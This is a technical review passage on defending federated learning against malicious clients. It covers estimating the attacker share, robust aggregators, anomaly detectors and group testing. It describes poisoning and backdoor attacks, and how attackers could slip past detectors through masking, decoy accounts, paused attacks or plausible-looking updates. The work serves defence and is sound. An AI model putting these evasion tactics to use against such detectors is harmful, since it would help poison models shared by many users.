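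For training, they assume that honest clients differ only so much. Each client's data pull the model in a certain direction, its gradient, and the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most G². In the worst case, training then stalls where the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is of order

$$\frac{\hat f\,G^2}{n-f-\hat f}$$

If every honest client had the same data, G would be zero and an overestimate would cost nothing in the long run.

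These are worst-case results, and the worst case for an overestimate involves no attack. In the proof for training, the malicious clients follow the protocol, and the damage comes from f̂ honest clients whose data differ from everyone else's. An aggregator designed to withstand f̂ attackers must be able to ignore those clients.

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the photographs among 16 clients, the malicious clients sent random noise, and the server used the trimmed mean. The table gives the final accuracy; random guessing would score 10%.

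| Assumed number f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Assuming three attackers when there were four ruined the model. Assuming seven lowered performance by less than two points when clients had similar data, but by 11 points when their data were very different. A defender whose clients have similar data can therefore set f̂ high without worrying about α. When clients' data are very different, assuming seven attackers would lower performance by 22 points if there were none.

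### A known share still varies from round to round

Even a defender who knows α has to allow for random variation between rounds. Suppose that 10% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 50 clients per round. The average round contains five malicious clients, but about 2.5% of rounds contain ten or more. To have a 95% chance that none of 1,000 rounds contains more than f̂ malicious clients, the defender has to set f̂ to 15. In an average round, that raises the lowest possible κ from 0.125 to 0.5.

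Larger rounds reduce the problem. With 500 clients per round, f̂ would have to be 78, which is 16% of the round instead of 30%. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) derives a condition on the sample size and f̂ that keeps the number of malicious clients within the limit with a chosen probability. Chen and colleagues say that its convergence proof requires f̂ to be a larger fraction of the sample than α is of the population.

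In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) make a similar calculation for 30 clients per round, a population that is 10% malicious, and a defence that tolerates 40%. They conclude that attackers will very likely exceed the limit within 25,000 rounds. This is too pessimistic, because they count every round with nine or more malicious clients as a breach, when the limit is 12. A round has more than 12 about twice in a million, so the chance of a breach in 25,000 rounds is about 6%.

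### Estimators that adapt

For some problems, the defender doesn't need to estimate the malicious share. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) start with any estimator that takes an assumed malicious share a and guarantees an error of at most e(a) as long as a is at least the true share α. The bound e(a) grows with a. They run the estimator at a series of settings and choose the smallest a whose result lies within e(a) + e(a′) of the result at every larger setting a′.

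Suppose the true value is 1.0, α is 8%, and the guaranteed error happens to equal the assumed share. The results might be:

| Assumed share | Guaranteed error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The result at 5% differs from the one at 10% by 2.05, far more than the 0.15 allowed, so the rule rejects the 5% result. The result at 10% agrees with both of those above it, so the rule returns 0.95.

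The results from any two settings at or above α agree, because each is within its guaranteed error of the truth. The smallest safe setting therefore always passes, and the rule chooses either that setting or a lower one. If it chooses a lower one, the result must still agree with the safe setting's result, so its error is at most three times the safe setting's guaranteed error. A version that is harder to compute reduces the factor to two, and Jain and colleagues prove that no method can do better. The extra computation is modest, since it takes about 40 runs to cover settings from 49% down to about 1%, each a tenth larger than the next.

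The method does not require knowing α, which is not identifiable, and the setting it chooses is not an estimate of α. If the attackers in the example had sent plausible values, the result at 5% might have been 0.97. The rule would have accepted that result, and the answer would have been fine, even though 8% of users were malicious.

The approach does require knowing e(a), which usually depends on how much honest contributions vary. Jain and colleagues show that it fails when both α and the honest spread are unknown. Suppose 90% of the values in a crowd are 0 and 10% are some larger number v. Either all users are honest and the true mean is 0.1v, or honest users always send 0, the true mean is 0, and the rest are attackers. No estimator can be accurate in both cases. Chen and colleagues' lower bound relies on nearly the same example. Servers in federated learning are usually in this position,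 because they don't know how much honest clients differ. Jain and colleagues leave gradient descent, the procedure behind most model training, as an open problem.

Some estimators are insensitive to the assumed level of corruption. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true level at 20% and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%. Most estimators performed almost identically, and only PGD got worse when the assumed level was too low. One reason is that some estimators use the assumed level only to decide how many points to remove at a time, and keep removing points until the data pass a test for corruption. But the study also tested the trimmed mean, for which the assumed level fixes the total amount removed. Its error can be unlimited in theory, so the corruption in this experiment was probably far from the worst case.

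### Wider confidence intervals

An accurate answer is less useful if nobody can tell how accurate it is. Suppose honest users' values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the defender wants its centre. The sample median has an error of order 1/√n + α, whether or not the defender knows α. To state a margin of error, however, the defender has to put a number on α. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, prove that if α is unknown, and could be anything up to 5%, the shortest valid interval has a length of order

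$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}}$$

The first term remains even when the data are perfectly clean. Going from 10,000 users to a million divides 1/√n by ten but reduces 1/√ln n by only 18%. Halving 1/√ln n from its value at 10,000 users would take 10¹⁶ users.

The logarithm comes from the tail of the bell curve. Values that look like a clean bell curve centred on 0 could also come from honest users whose true centre is slightly above 0, plus a few attackers adding low values to disguise the shift. In the second case there would be slightly too many high values, because attackers can add values but can't remove honest ones. For a small enough shift, this excess appears only far out in the tail, where the sample may have no values, since the highest of n values typically lies only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the centre.

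At realistic sample sizes, adapting to α may not be worthwhile. For 10,000 clean values, the ordinary 95% interval is 0.04 wide. Luo and Gao's formula for a known share, with α set to the 5% maximum, gives a width of about 0.33. Their adaptive interval, which is optimal up to a constant factor as the sample grows, would be about 1.2 wide, so here the defender would do better to assume 5% from the start.

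*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) shows a similar gap between known and unknown α for count data. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) study weaker attackers, who can shift the average of their values but can't control the random noise in them. Not knowing α still lengthens the interval. If the noise level is also unknown, the length can't shrink faster than $n^{-1/8}$, so a hundred times as many users would not quite halve it.

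With many parameters, computation can also be a problem. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) replace the interval with a region in d dimensions and find that the smallest possible diameter follows almost the same formula, with n/d in place of n. But computing such a region appears to be infeasible. Given enough data and few enough attackers, their algorithm can achieve a diameter of about 1/√m, but its running time and sample size grow like d raised to a multiple of m. Halving the diameter would raise both to roughly the fourth power. They prove that no statistical-query algorithm can be much faster. This is a broad class of algorithms that learn about the data only through approximate averages. Fast algorithms can still compute the estimate itself with the best possible error, without knowing α.

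### Several models instead of one

None of this helps when most clients are malicious. *List-decodable learning* returns several answers instead of one, and at least one of them is good. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models. In each round it picks one model and one client at random, and adds the client's updated version of that model to the list. Every client then votes for the model that performs best on its own data, and the server drops the model with the fewest votes.

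If a share α of clients is malicious, the list must have at least 1/(1 − α) models, rounded down. For 80%, that is five. A round then has six candidates, and the least popular gets at most a sixth of the votes, or 16.7%. If the honest 20% all vote for the same model, it can't come last, however the attackers vote.

The method still requires an upper limit on α, because that limit determines the length of the list. It is also slow, because a round is sure to make progress only if the server happens to pick both an honest client and the best model, which in this example has a probability of 0.2 × 1/5, or 4%. Every client has to download and test the whole list in every round, which would be a heavy burden on millions of phones. The convergence proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum.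 Neural networks don't satisfy the second condition, although the method also withstood malicious majorities in experiments with small networks. At the end, each client has to use its own data to choose a model from the list.

### A small trusted dataset

A server with a small clean dataset can produce a single model even when most clients are malicious. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that combines this dataset with the clients' updates. Attackers who are outnumbered, or who have to hide among honest clients, can't move the average far in any direction without making the updates more spread out in that direction. The server therefore looks for the directions in which the updates vary most and removes clients that stand out there. It then uses the gradient from its clean data in the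 few directions that remain suspicious, and the average of the remaining clients' updates in all others.

If the attackers' choice of which clients to corrupt is random, the error is of order

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

where σ measures the variation between individual records, N is the number of clean records and k is the number of records each client holds. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Going from 20% malicious clients to 80% only doubles the bound, and it doesn't grow with the number of parameters, provided that the number of clients does.

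The server still has to choose how many directions to treat as suspicious, and the theorem requires more than 8/(1 − α). When 80% of clients are malicious, that is more than 40. Liu, Huang and colleagues used five in their experiments, which had 400 malicious clients out of 500 and 50 clean records. The method matched or beat earlier ones that also use clean data, and its advantage grew with the number of parameters, but the theorem doesn't cover so few directions. The attackers in these tests sent either random noise or their true gradients with the sign reversed.

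The theory also assumes that the clean data come from the same distribution as the clients' data and are hidden from the attacker. Such data may be hard to get in federated learning, where the server often has no data because the clients' records are private.

FedVal uses trusted data to avoid removing a fixed number of clients. Valadi and colleagues argue that any fixed number has to be high, since the true number of malicious clients is unknown and varies between rounds, and that removing many clients will repeatedly exclude honest ones with unusual data. The same people lose out in Chen and colleagues' worst case. FedVal tests each client's model on a small validation set and gives it more weight if it does better than the average client's, especially on classes where the shared model is weak. Clients with very poor scores get a weight of zero.

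In one test, 70% of clients had no examples of two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. FedVal learned those classes, while most of the other methods had almost zero accuracy on them. On handwritten characters, FedVal reached 53% accuracy on lowercase letters, the rarest group, compared with 32% for plain averaging. It also trained successfully with 80% of clients malicious, whereas two defences that remove a fixed number of clients failed at 40%. About ten validation examples per class were enough for FedVal.

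These results come from simulations, and Valadi and colleagues prove no bounds like those above. They also acknowledge that, because FedVal compares each client with the average, one attacker could send a terrible model to lower the average and make accomplices' milder attacks look good by comparison. They expect this to matter little for classification, but they did not test it on regression, where a single client's loss can be arbitrarily large.

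## Simulated federated training: reading the share from individual scores

FedVal judges clients against clean validation data. A server without such data must estimate the number of malicious clients from anomaly scores alone. To test methods for this, researchers split a public dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or MNIST, among a hundred to a few thousand simulated clients and make a chosen fraction α of them malicious. They can then compare the estimate with α. Some researchers report only the final model's accuracy, which can be high even when the estimate is wrong.

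### Where to cut a sorted list

Suppose ten clients have these anomaly scores:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 14

If attackers score higher than honest clients, we can estimate their share by choosing a cutoff score and counting the clients above it. The simplest rule is to put the cutoff in the largest gap between scores, which here lies between 9 and 14. This gives an estimate of one malicious client, or 10%.

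Another common rule, *k-means* with two clusters, chooses the cut that minimizes the sum of squared distances between each score and its group's average. Cutting off the 14 alone gives a sum of 60.9, while cutting off the three highest scores gives 31.5, the lowest possible, so the estimate becomes 30%. On a sorted list, this is the same as a least-squares search for a *change point*, the position at which the average score jumps.

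Both rules always produce two groups, so neither can report that there are no attackers. The *gap statistic* checks first whether there is more than one cluster. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and computes $V_k$, the sum of squared distances when k-means divides them into k clusters. It then does the same for B sets of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have no real clusters, and compares the two:

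$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log V^*_{kb}-\log V_k$$

Here $V^*_{kb}$ is the sum for the b-th random set. Splitting any list lowers the sum, so a second cluster counts as real only if it lowers the sum clearly more than a second cluster would for random numbers. The rule takes the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k+1) minus a margin for chance.

Splitting the ten scores into two clusters lowers the sum from 148.9 to 31.5, a factor of 4.7. The factor is 4 for a long list of evenly spread numbers and higher on average for a list of only ten, so the gap statistic finds a single cluster and the estimate is zero. If the three highest scores had been 12, 13 and 14, the factor would have been 17.8, and all three rules would have given an estimate of 30%.

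Density clustering groups clients whose scores lie close together and leaves isolated clients as outliers. HDBSCAN, a widely used version, determines the number of clusters automatically, but the user must set a minimum cluster size. With a minimum of four, three attackers could never form their own cluster, however strange their scores. If the minimum is more than half of the clients, only one cluster can form, so choosing this setting means assuming that most clients are honest. Whether the estimate includes small groups of attackers then depends on how the defender treats outliers.

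### Scores that build up over rounds

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, apply the gap statistic to scores that accumulate over several rounds. An honest client's update follows from its data and the current model, so the server should be able to predict it from the client's previous update. Attackers make their updates up, which should make them harder to predict. The prediction for client i in round t is

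$$\hat g_i^{\,t}=g_i^{\,t-1}+\hat H^t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

where $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is the client's last update, $w_t$ is the shared model, and $\hat H^t$ estimates how updates change as the model moves. The server computes one $\hat H^t$ from the recent history of the shared model and uses it for everybody.

A client's score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, divided by the total of these distances over all clients and averaged over the last ten rounds. From the 50th round on, the server applies the gap statistic every round. As soon as the server finds more than one cluster, it splits the clients into two groups with k-means, removes the group with the higher average score, and restarts training.

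The simulations had 100 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 300 for FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client held one writer's work. In the main tests, 28% of clients were malicious. Zhang and colleagues chose this figure because one of the attacks needs four equal groups. They ran four attacks against four ways of combining updates. One attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, and the other three plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer.

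They report the false-positive rate and the fraction of attackers missed, but not the estimated share. It follows from the two rates, as 72% times the false-positive rate plus 28% times the detection rate. For CIFAR-10, where the right answer is 28%, the results are:

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 35% | 31% | 28% | 28% |
| Scaling (enlarged backdoor updates) | 32% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
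| Distributed backdoor (trigger split among four groups) | 33% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| A Little Is Enough (updates kept in a plausible range) | 28% | 36% | 35% | 37% |

Across the three datasets, FLDetector made no mistakes in 31 of 48 cases. (One of the other entries lists a detection accuracy of 97% and a miss rate of 100%, which can't both be right.) With plain averaging, the estimate was too high in nine of 12 cases and reached 42%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust aggregators keep attackers from distorting the shared model's history, which makes $\hat H^t$ more accurate.

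The 28% in the bottom left of the table matches the true share only by coincidence. FLDetector flagged about ten honest clients and missed about ten attackers, so the errors cancelled. If we compared only the shares, this result would look perfect, even though more than a third of the flagged clients were honest.

How much a missed attacker matters depends on the aggregator. On MNIST with plain averaging, FLDetector missed three of the 28 attackers who used the scaling attack and removed the rest, but the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with the median, it missed two attackers who used the A Little Is Enough attack, and the backdoor worked 1.8% of the time, so a rough estimate of the malicious share could be enough in that case.

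Detection got worse as the number of attackers grew. On CIFAR-10, accuracy began to fall once more than 30 of 100 clients were malicious in the untargeted attack, and more than 20 in the A Little Is Enough attack. The score also can't detect some attackers. When malicious clients paused their attack, their average score fell to about the same level as honest clients'. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, point out that clients who poison their data but otherwise follow the training procedure send perfectly consistent updates.

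The method also needs each client's update from the previous round. In the simulations, every client took part in every round, but in a system like Gboard, most devices take part so rarely that the server would have no recent update to use in predicting the next one.

### Choosing the number by likelihood

FedRA was built for training that uses a small sample of clients each round. Yi and colleagues score each client by the distance between its update and those of its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to clients that claim more data, since updates from larger datasets should agree more closely. They then assume that the scores follow the two-part mixture described in the mathematical results, with one bell curve for honest clients and one for malicious clients, and that every malicious client scores higher than every honest one.

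For every possible number f of malicious clients among the n in the round, FedRA computes how well the cut fits. Leaving out constants, it chooses

$$\hat f=\arg\max_f\bigl[\ln p(f)-(n-f)\ln s_0-f\ln s_1\bigr]$$

where $s_0$ is the standard deviation of the n − f lowest scores and $s_1$ that of the f highest. The last two terms favour cuts that leave both groups compact. The first is the probability that a random sample of n clients contains f malicious ones. For the ten scores above, a cut with four malicious clients fits very slightly better than one with three if p(f) is left out. A server that expected 10% of clients to be malicious would choose three, because drawing four attackers would be about five times less likely.

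To calculate p(f), the server must know how many clients in the whole population are malicious. Yi and colleagues gave it the true number in their experiments. FedRA therefore estimates how far a round departs from a known α, which is useful for setting the aggregator but doesn't tell a defender what α is. If the assumed total is wrong, p(f) pulls every round's estimate toward the wrong value. With 50 clients per round and an assumed share of 10%, p(f) is more than 80 times as high for a round with five attackers as for one with 12. The scores can outweigh this difference if those of malicious and benign clients are widely separated, but may not if they overlap.

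The simulations had about 3,000 clients, 10% of them malicious, and drew 50 per round. On CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of news articles, using FedRA's estimate of the number of attackers led to a more accurate model than fixing that number at five, the average per round, or at 15, which almost no round exceeds. Yi and colleagues don't report how far the estimates were from the true counts, and the models' accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the estimates were typically off by one client or by four.

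The formula also can't be used when a round has fewer than two malicious clients, because $s_1$ is a standard deviation and needs at least two scores. If 10% of all clients are malicious and each round includes 50 clients, this happens in about 3% of rounds. If only 2% were malicious, it would happen in 74% of rounds.

*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the number of malicious clients among those helping to calibrate a model that has already been trained. In *conformal prediction*, the model answers with a set of possible labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Each client measures how badly the model fits its own data and sends the server a histogram of the results. The server uses these histograms to decide how large the sets must be. When 40% of clients sent false histograms designed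 to make the sets too small, the sets contained the right label only 81% to 84% of the time.

Rob-FCP first ranks clients by the average distance between each client's histogram and those of its nearest neighbours. It sets the number of neighbours by initially assuming that half of the clients are honest. For each possible number z of honest clients, it then fits a multidimensional bell curve to the z best-ranked histograms. It averages the logarithm of these histograms' likelihood under the curve and subtracts the same average for the remaining clients. It chooses the z with the largest difference as its estimate, which the server can use as a new starting guess to repeat the procedure.

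Kang and colleagues directly compare the estimated number of malicious clients with the true number, a comparison missing from the FLDetector and FedRA tables. They report that the two numbers are close on five datasets, including sleep recordings and pathology images. They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the estimate is exactly right, and the bound approaches 100% as attackers move further from the honest clients.

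That theorem covers only blatant attackers. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the starting guess is the recommended 50 honest ones. Even in the most favourable case, the bound reaches 90% only if every attacker is at least 66 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest client. The guarantee therefore explains little of the good experimental results. Like FedRA, Rob-FCP also has difficulty with clean crowds, because its formula divides by the number of malicious clients, which is then zero.

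Attackers are probably easier to count during calibration than during training. Kang and colleagues argue that honest clients' histograms differ from one another much less than their training updates do, because the model has already converged and a histogram has far fewer dimensions. This makes an attacker's histogram easier to distinguish. Attackers who send nearly honest histograms may go uncounted, but they can shift the calibration only slightly.

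### Honest clients with unusual data

Honest updates can differ widely during training. FedRA performed worse when Yi and colleagues gave most clients images of only one class. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 58% to 60% under two sophisticated attacks but only 44% to 50% under plain label flipping, in which clients train on false labels. Yi and colleagues blame the removal of honest clients. If a client has a large dataset of a single class, few others are likely to hold that class, so its update has no close neighbours, and the size of its dataset raises its score further. When the attackers' updates are not very extreme, such clients can rank among the most suspicious.

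The estimate therefore counts unusual honest clients as attackers. If α is 5% and a tenth of honest clients have data odd enough to land in the upper group, the estimate will be 14.5%, even if the method catches every attacker. FLDetector's accuracy also fell once the clients' data varied enough, and how much variation this took depended on the attack. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when some attackers want to lower accuracy and others want to plant a specific error.

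Honest clients can also look suspicious by being too similar to each other. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025) say in *FedNIA* that FoolsGold, which looks for clients with matching updates, is prone to flagging honest participants. In their method, the server feeds random noise through each client's model and records how strongly each layer responds. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical patterns, then tries to reproduce these responses, and the server treats a client with a large error as suspicious. The method needs no test data but assumes that most clients are honest.

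Jia and colleagues separate unusual honest clients from attackers by giving each client a second score. Their method, FLForensics, starts after an attack has succeeded and somebody has noticed an input x that the finished model wrongly labels y. The server goes back through stored updates and calculates how much each client contributed to the mistake:

$$s_i=-\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top} g_i^{\,t}$$

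The loss ℓ is low when the model is likely to answer y, and its gradient ∇ℓ shows which changes to the model would raise the loss. The step size in round t is $\eta_t$. A client whose updates repeatedly pushed the model toward the wrong answer gets a high score.

An honest client with many genuine examples of y also has a high $s_i$. For example, if the attack makes the model read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit, a client with thousands of photographs of speed limits will have pushed the model toward that answer too. The server therefore computes a second score, $s_i'$, with random noise in place of x. The honest client scores high on both because it has pushed the model toward y in general. An attacker has mostly linked y to the particular input x, so $s_i$ is high and $s_i'$ is low.

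FLForensics groups the pairs of scores with HDBSCAN and keeps the clusters whose average $s_i$ is positive. It divides each kept cluster's total $s_i'$ by its total $s_i$, and flags the cluster if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the kept clusters combined. It tests outliers individually against the same limit, so it can still catch an attacker who belongs to no cluster.

Because the limit is an average of the clusters' own ratios, at least one cluster always falls at or below it. The method will therefore flag at least one client whenever any cluster has a positive average. That makes sense if an attack has certainly taken place, but the method would also flag clients after an ordinary model error. Jia and colleagues report that it identified attackers accurately on five datasets. However, the number of clients it flags is at best an estimate of how many took part in one particular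 attack, and would not include attackers with a different target.

### Attackers who hide one another

The server judges each client's score against the scores of all clients, including attackers, so attackers can affect how it judges other clients. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) describes *masking*, in which one anomaly makes another look normal, and *swamping*, in which anomalies make normal cases look anomalous.

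A popular rule flags scores more than three standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a share α of clients are attackers who all score M, and everyone else scores 0. The mean is αM and the standard deviation is $M\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. With 5% attackers, the threshold is 0.70M and the rule catches all of them, but with 15% the threshold rises to 1.22M and it catches none. The rule fails once attackers make up 10% of clients, however large M is, because the threshold grows in proportion to M. In a list of only ten scores, no score can be more than three standard deviations above the mean.

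*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) uses such a rule, with an adjustable number of standard deviations. It proves that false accusations become exponentially rarer as that number rises, assuming that the clients' scores follow a single bell curve. A crowd in which attackers form a large second group doesn't fit this assumption. Zohrevand and Glässer give a similar range from experience with computer intrusions. They say that detectors for rare events normally do well when 1% to 10% of cases are anomalous, and may fail when more than 30% are.

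Clustering avoids this trap, since a large group of attackers is easier to find than a small one, but it can miss careful attackers when others are reckless. Suppose 70 honest clients score about 1, 15 careful attackers score about 3, and 15 reckless ones score about 20. Both k-means with two clusters and the largest-gap rule will group the careful attackers with the honest clients and estimate the malicious share at 15% instead of 30%. FLDetector would do the same with these scores, because it always splits the clients into two groups, even when the gap statistic finds three. An attacker with spare accounts could use some as decoys. Removing the first group and running the detector again would help if the careful attackers were far enough from the honest clients to form a cluster.

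Swamping occurred in the earlier example with seven clients, where the median was a safer centre than the average. The 2020 survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* makes the same point about colluding clients. The three-standard-deviation rule needs a robust measure of spread as well as a robust centre, because the inflated standard deviation was the main reason the rule missed the attackers in the example with 15% attackers.

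### Small shares and clean crowds

Simulations usually have many attackers. FedRA's tests used 10% malicious clients, FLDetector's main tests used 28%, and Rob-FCP's ranged from 10% to 40%. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) calls 25% "moderate" and also tests 50% and 75%. Such shares test an aggregator severely, but they make a second cluster easier to find.

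The gap statistic shows how much easier. Suppose honest and malicious scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the malicious ones are shifted upward by μ. In a large crowd, separating the two groups divides the sum of squared distances by about 1 + α(1 − α)μ². This has to exceed 4, the factor for evenly spread numbers, before the gap statistic will report a second cluster. The required shifts are:

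| Malicious share | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 28% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 5.8 |
| 5% | 7.9 |
| 1% | 17.4 |

A defender who knew the distribution of honest scores would find a client five standard deviations from the mean highly suspicious. But if such clients made up 5% of the crowd, the gap statistic would not detect them as a separate group, and FLDetector would estimate the malicious share at zero.

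Skipping the gap statistic is worse. When all clients are honest and their scores are bell-shaped, k-means splits them in half, which gives an estimate of 50% malicious. The estimate is nearly the same when 1% of clients are attackers, unless the attackers score at least about nine standard deviations above the honest average. When they score lower than that, splitting the honest majority reduces the squared distances more than separating the attackers does.

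Even with the gap statistic, a false alarm can occur when every client is honest. FLDetector repeats its test in every round from the 50th on, so a run of 2,000 rounds gives it nearly 2,000 chances to find two clusters, though successive tests share most of their data. All of its published detection tables have 28% malicious clients, so they don't show how often false alarms occur when there are no malicious clients. The risk is greatest when honest clients fall into distinct groups. If 30 of 100 honest hospitals use a different scanner and their scores form a separate group well above the others, the gap statistic will correctly find two clusters, and the estimated malicious share will be 30%.

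## Experiments that test groups of users

The methods in the previous section need a score for each client, which secure aggregation hides. A server that sees only the sum of several clients' updates can still run a *group test*, which uses one check on the sum to detect whether any of those clients is malicious. For example, it can check whether a model built from the group's updates does badly on a few clean examples. One test reveals little about any particular client, but the fraction of groups that pass depends on α.

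### Counting clean groups

Suppose the server puts users into groups of g at random. A group is clean only if all its members are honest, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^g$ in a large population. If a fraction c of the groups pass, setting the two equal gives

$$\hat\alpha = 1-c^{1/g}$$

If 35 out of 100 groups of ten pass, the estimate is 1 − 0.35^0.1, or 10.0%. With m groups, its standard error is

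$$\frac{1-\hat\alpha}{g}\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c\,m}}$$

which comes to 1.2 percentage points here. Testing the same 1,000 users one by one would give about 0.95 points, so the server loses surprisingly little by looking only at groups.

This estimate assumes a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test flags 5% of clean groups and misses 10% of contaminated ones. If q is the true fraction of clean groups, the fraction that pass is 0.95q + 0.10(1 − q). Setting this to 0.35 gives q = 29.4%, which raises the estimate of α to 11.5% and its standard error to 1.7 points. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to groups instead of users. A defender who doesn't know how many contaminated groups pass can assume that none do, which gives a lower bound on α of 1 − (0.35/0.95)^0.1, or 9.5%.

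False positives inflate the estimate less in group tests than in individual tests. If a crowd has no attackers, an individual test with a 5% false-positive rate flags 5% of users. A test on groups of ten with the same rate flags 5% of groups, which the formula converts to a malicious share of only 0.5%, because one malicious member is enough to make a group fail. But this advantage disappears if the false positives come from honest users with unusual data. If each honest user had a 5% chance of making the whole group fail, 40% of clean groups would fail, and the estimate would be 5% again.

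### Groups that are too large

At α = 10%, a group of 50 has about a 1 in 200 chance of being clean. If the server tests 100 such groups, there is a 60% chance that none is clean, in which case the formula gives a malicious share of 100%. If exactly one group is clean, the formula gives 8.8%. The same problem arises with smaller groups when there are more attackers. *Estimating viral prevalence with data fusion for adaptive two‐phase pooled sampling* notes that with pools of ten, nearly every pool tests positive once more than half the population is infected, so the results can't distinguish 50% from 100%.

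For a perfect test, the most precise group size is the one at which about 20% of groups are clean, according to Brault, Mallein and Rupprecht (2021), in *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance*. At α = 10% that means groups of 15, and at 1% it means groups of about 160. For 100 groups and a true share of 10%, the formula gives:

| Group size | Clean groups | Standard error, in percentage points |
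|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 1.2 |
| 15 | 21% | 1.2 |
| 30 | 4% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.5% | usually no estimate |

The best group size depends on α, which the defender is trying to estimate. Brault and colleagues suggest starting from a guess, testing some groups, and adjusting the size based on the results. A defender who has no idea of α should start with small groups, because groups that are too small only widen the margin of error, while groups that are too large can provide no information at all. In an example where 3% of the population is infected, Brault and colleagues calculate that measuring the share to within 0.2 percentage points would take 29,100 individual tests, 1,349 tests of pools of 50, or 10,378 tests of pools of 200.

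The estimate is also slightly too high on average. Biggerstaff and Hepworth (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for a Proportion Estimated From Pooled Samples*, describe a standard correction. For groups of equal size, it amounts to adding just under half a clean group to the count:

$$\hat\alpha = 1-\left(\frac{C+\nu}{m+\nu}\right)^{1/g},\qquad \nu=\frac{g-1}{2g}$$

Here C is the number of clean groups out of m. With 35 clean groups out of 100, the correction only changes the estimate from 10.0% to 9.9%. When the test flags all 100 groups of 50, the correction changes the estimate from 100% to 10.1%. But the formula would also give 10.1% if 80% of users were malicious, because the test would still flag all 100 groups.

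Clients often drop out of a round, which leaves groups of different sizes. There is then no simple formula, but the server can find the α that satisfies

$$\sum_{\text{flagged groups}}\frac{g_i}{1-(1-\alpha)^{g_i}} = N$$

where $g_i$ is the size of group i and N is the total number of users in all groups.

### Pooled tests in medicine

Brault and colleagues trace group testing to R. Dorfman, who proposed it in 1943 to find people with syphilis using as few tests as possible. A laboratory mixes several people's samples into a pool and tests the pool. A negative result clears everyone in it, so the method saves the most tests when nearly all pools are negative. But estimating the infected share works best when about 80% of pools are positive, so a design suited to finding infected people can be poor for estimating their share.

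Much of the work on estimation came from the study of insects. Biggerstaff and Hepworth credit Chiang and Reeves with the first confidence intervals, for pools of one or two sizes, and Walter and colleagues with extending them to pools of any size. One of Walter's experiments tested 2,421 mosquitoes in 23 pools, six of which contained yellow fever virus. Biggerstaff and Hepworth estimate from these results that about 0.28% of the mosquitoes carried the virus.

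Epidemiologists usually pool samples to save tests. A federated server pools updates because it isn't allowed to look at them individually, much as a survey might pool blood samples from people who will give them only anonymously. *Estimating HIV prevalence from surveys with low individual consent rates* explains that these pools must be small enough that some test negative, but large enough to protect the anonymity of the people in them.

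### Scores that rise with the number of attackers

A graded score can distinguish a group with one attacker from a group with five, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do. If every attacker shifts their update by δ, the average update of a group of g users with k attackers shifts by kδ/g, so the groups' scores fall into evenly spaced levels. With groups of ten and α = 10%, about 35% of groups are at the lowest level, 39% one level up, 19% two levels up, and the rest higher.

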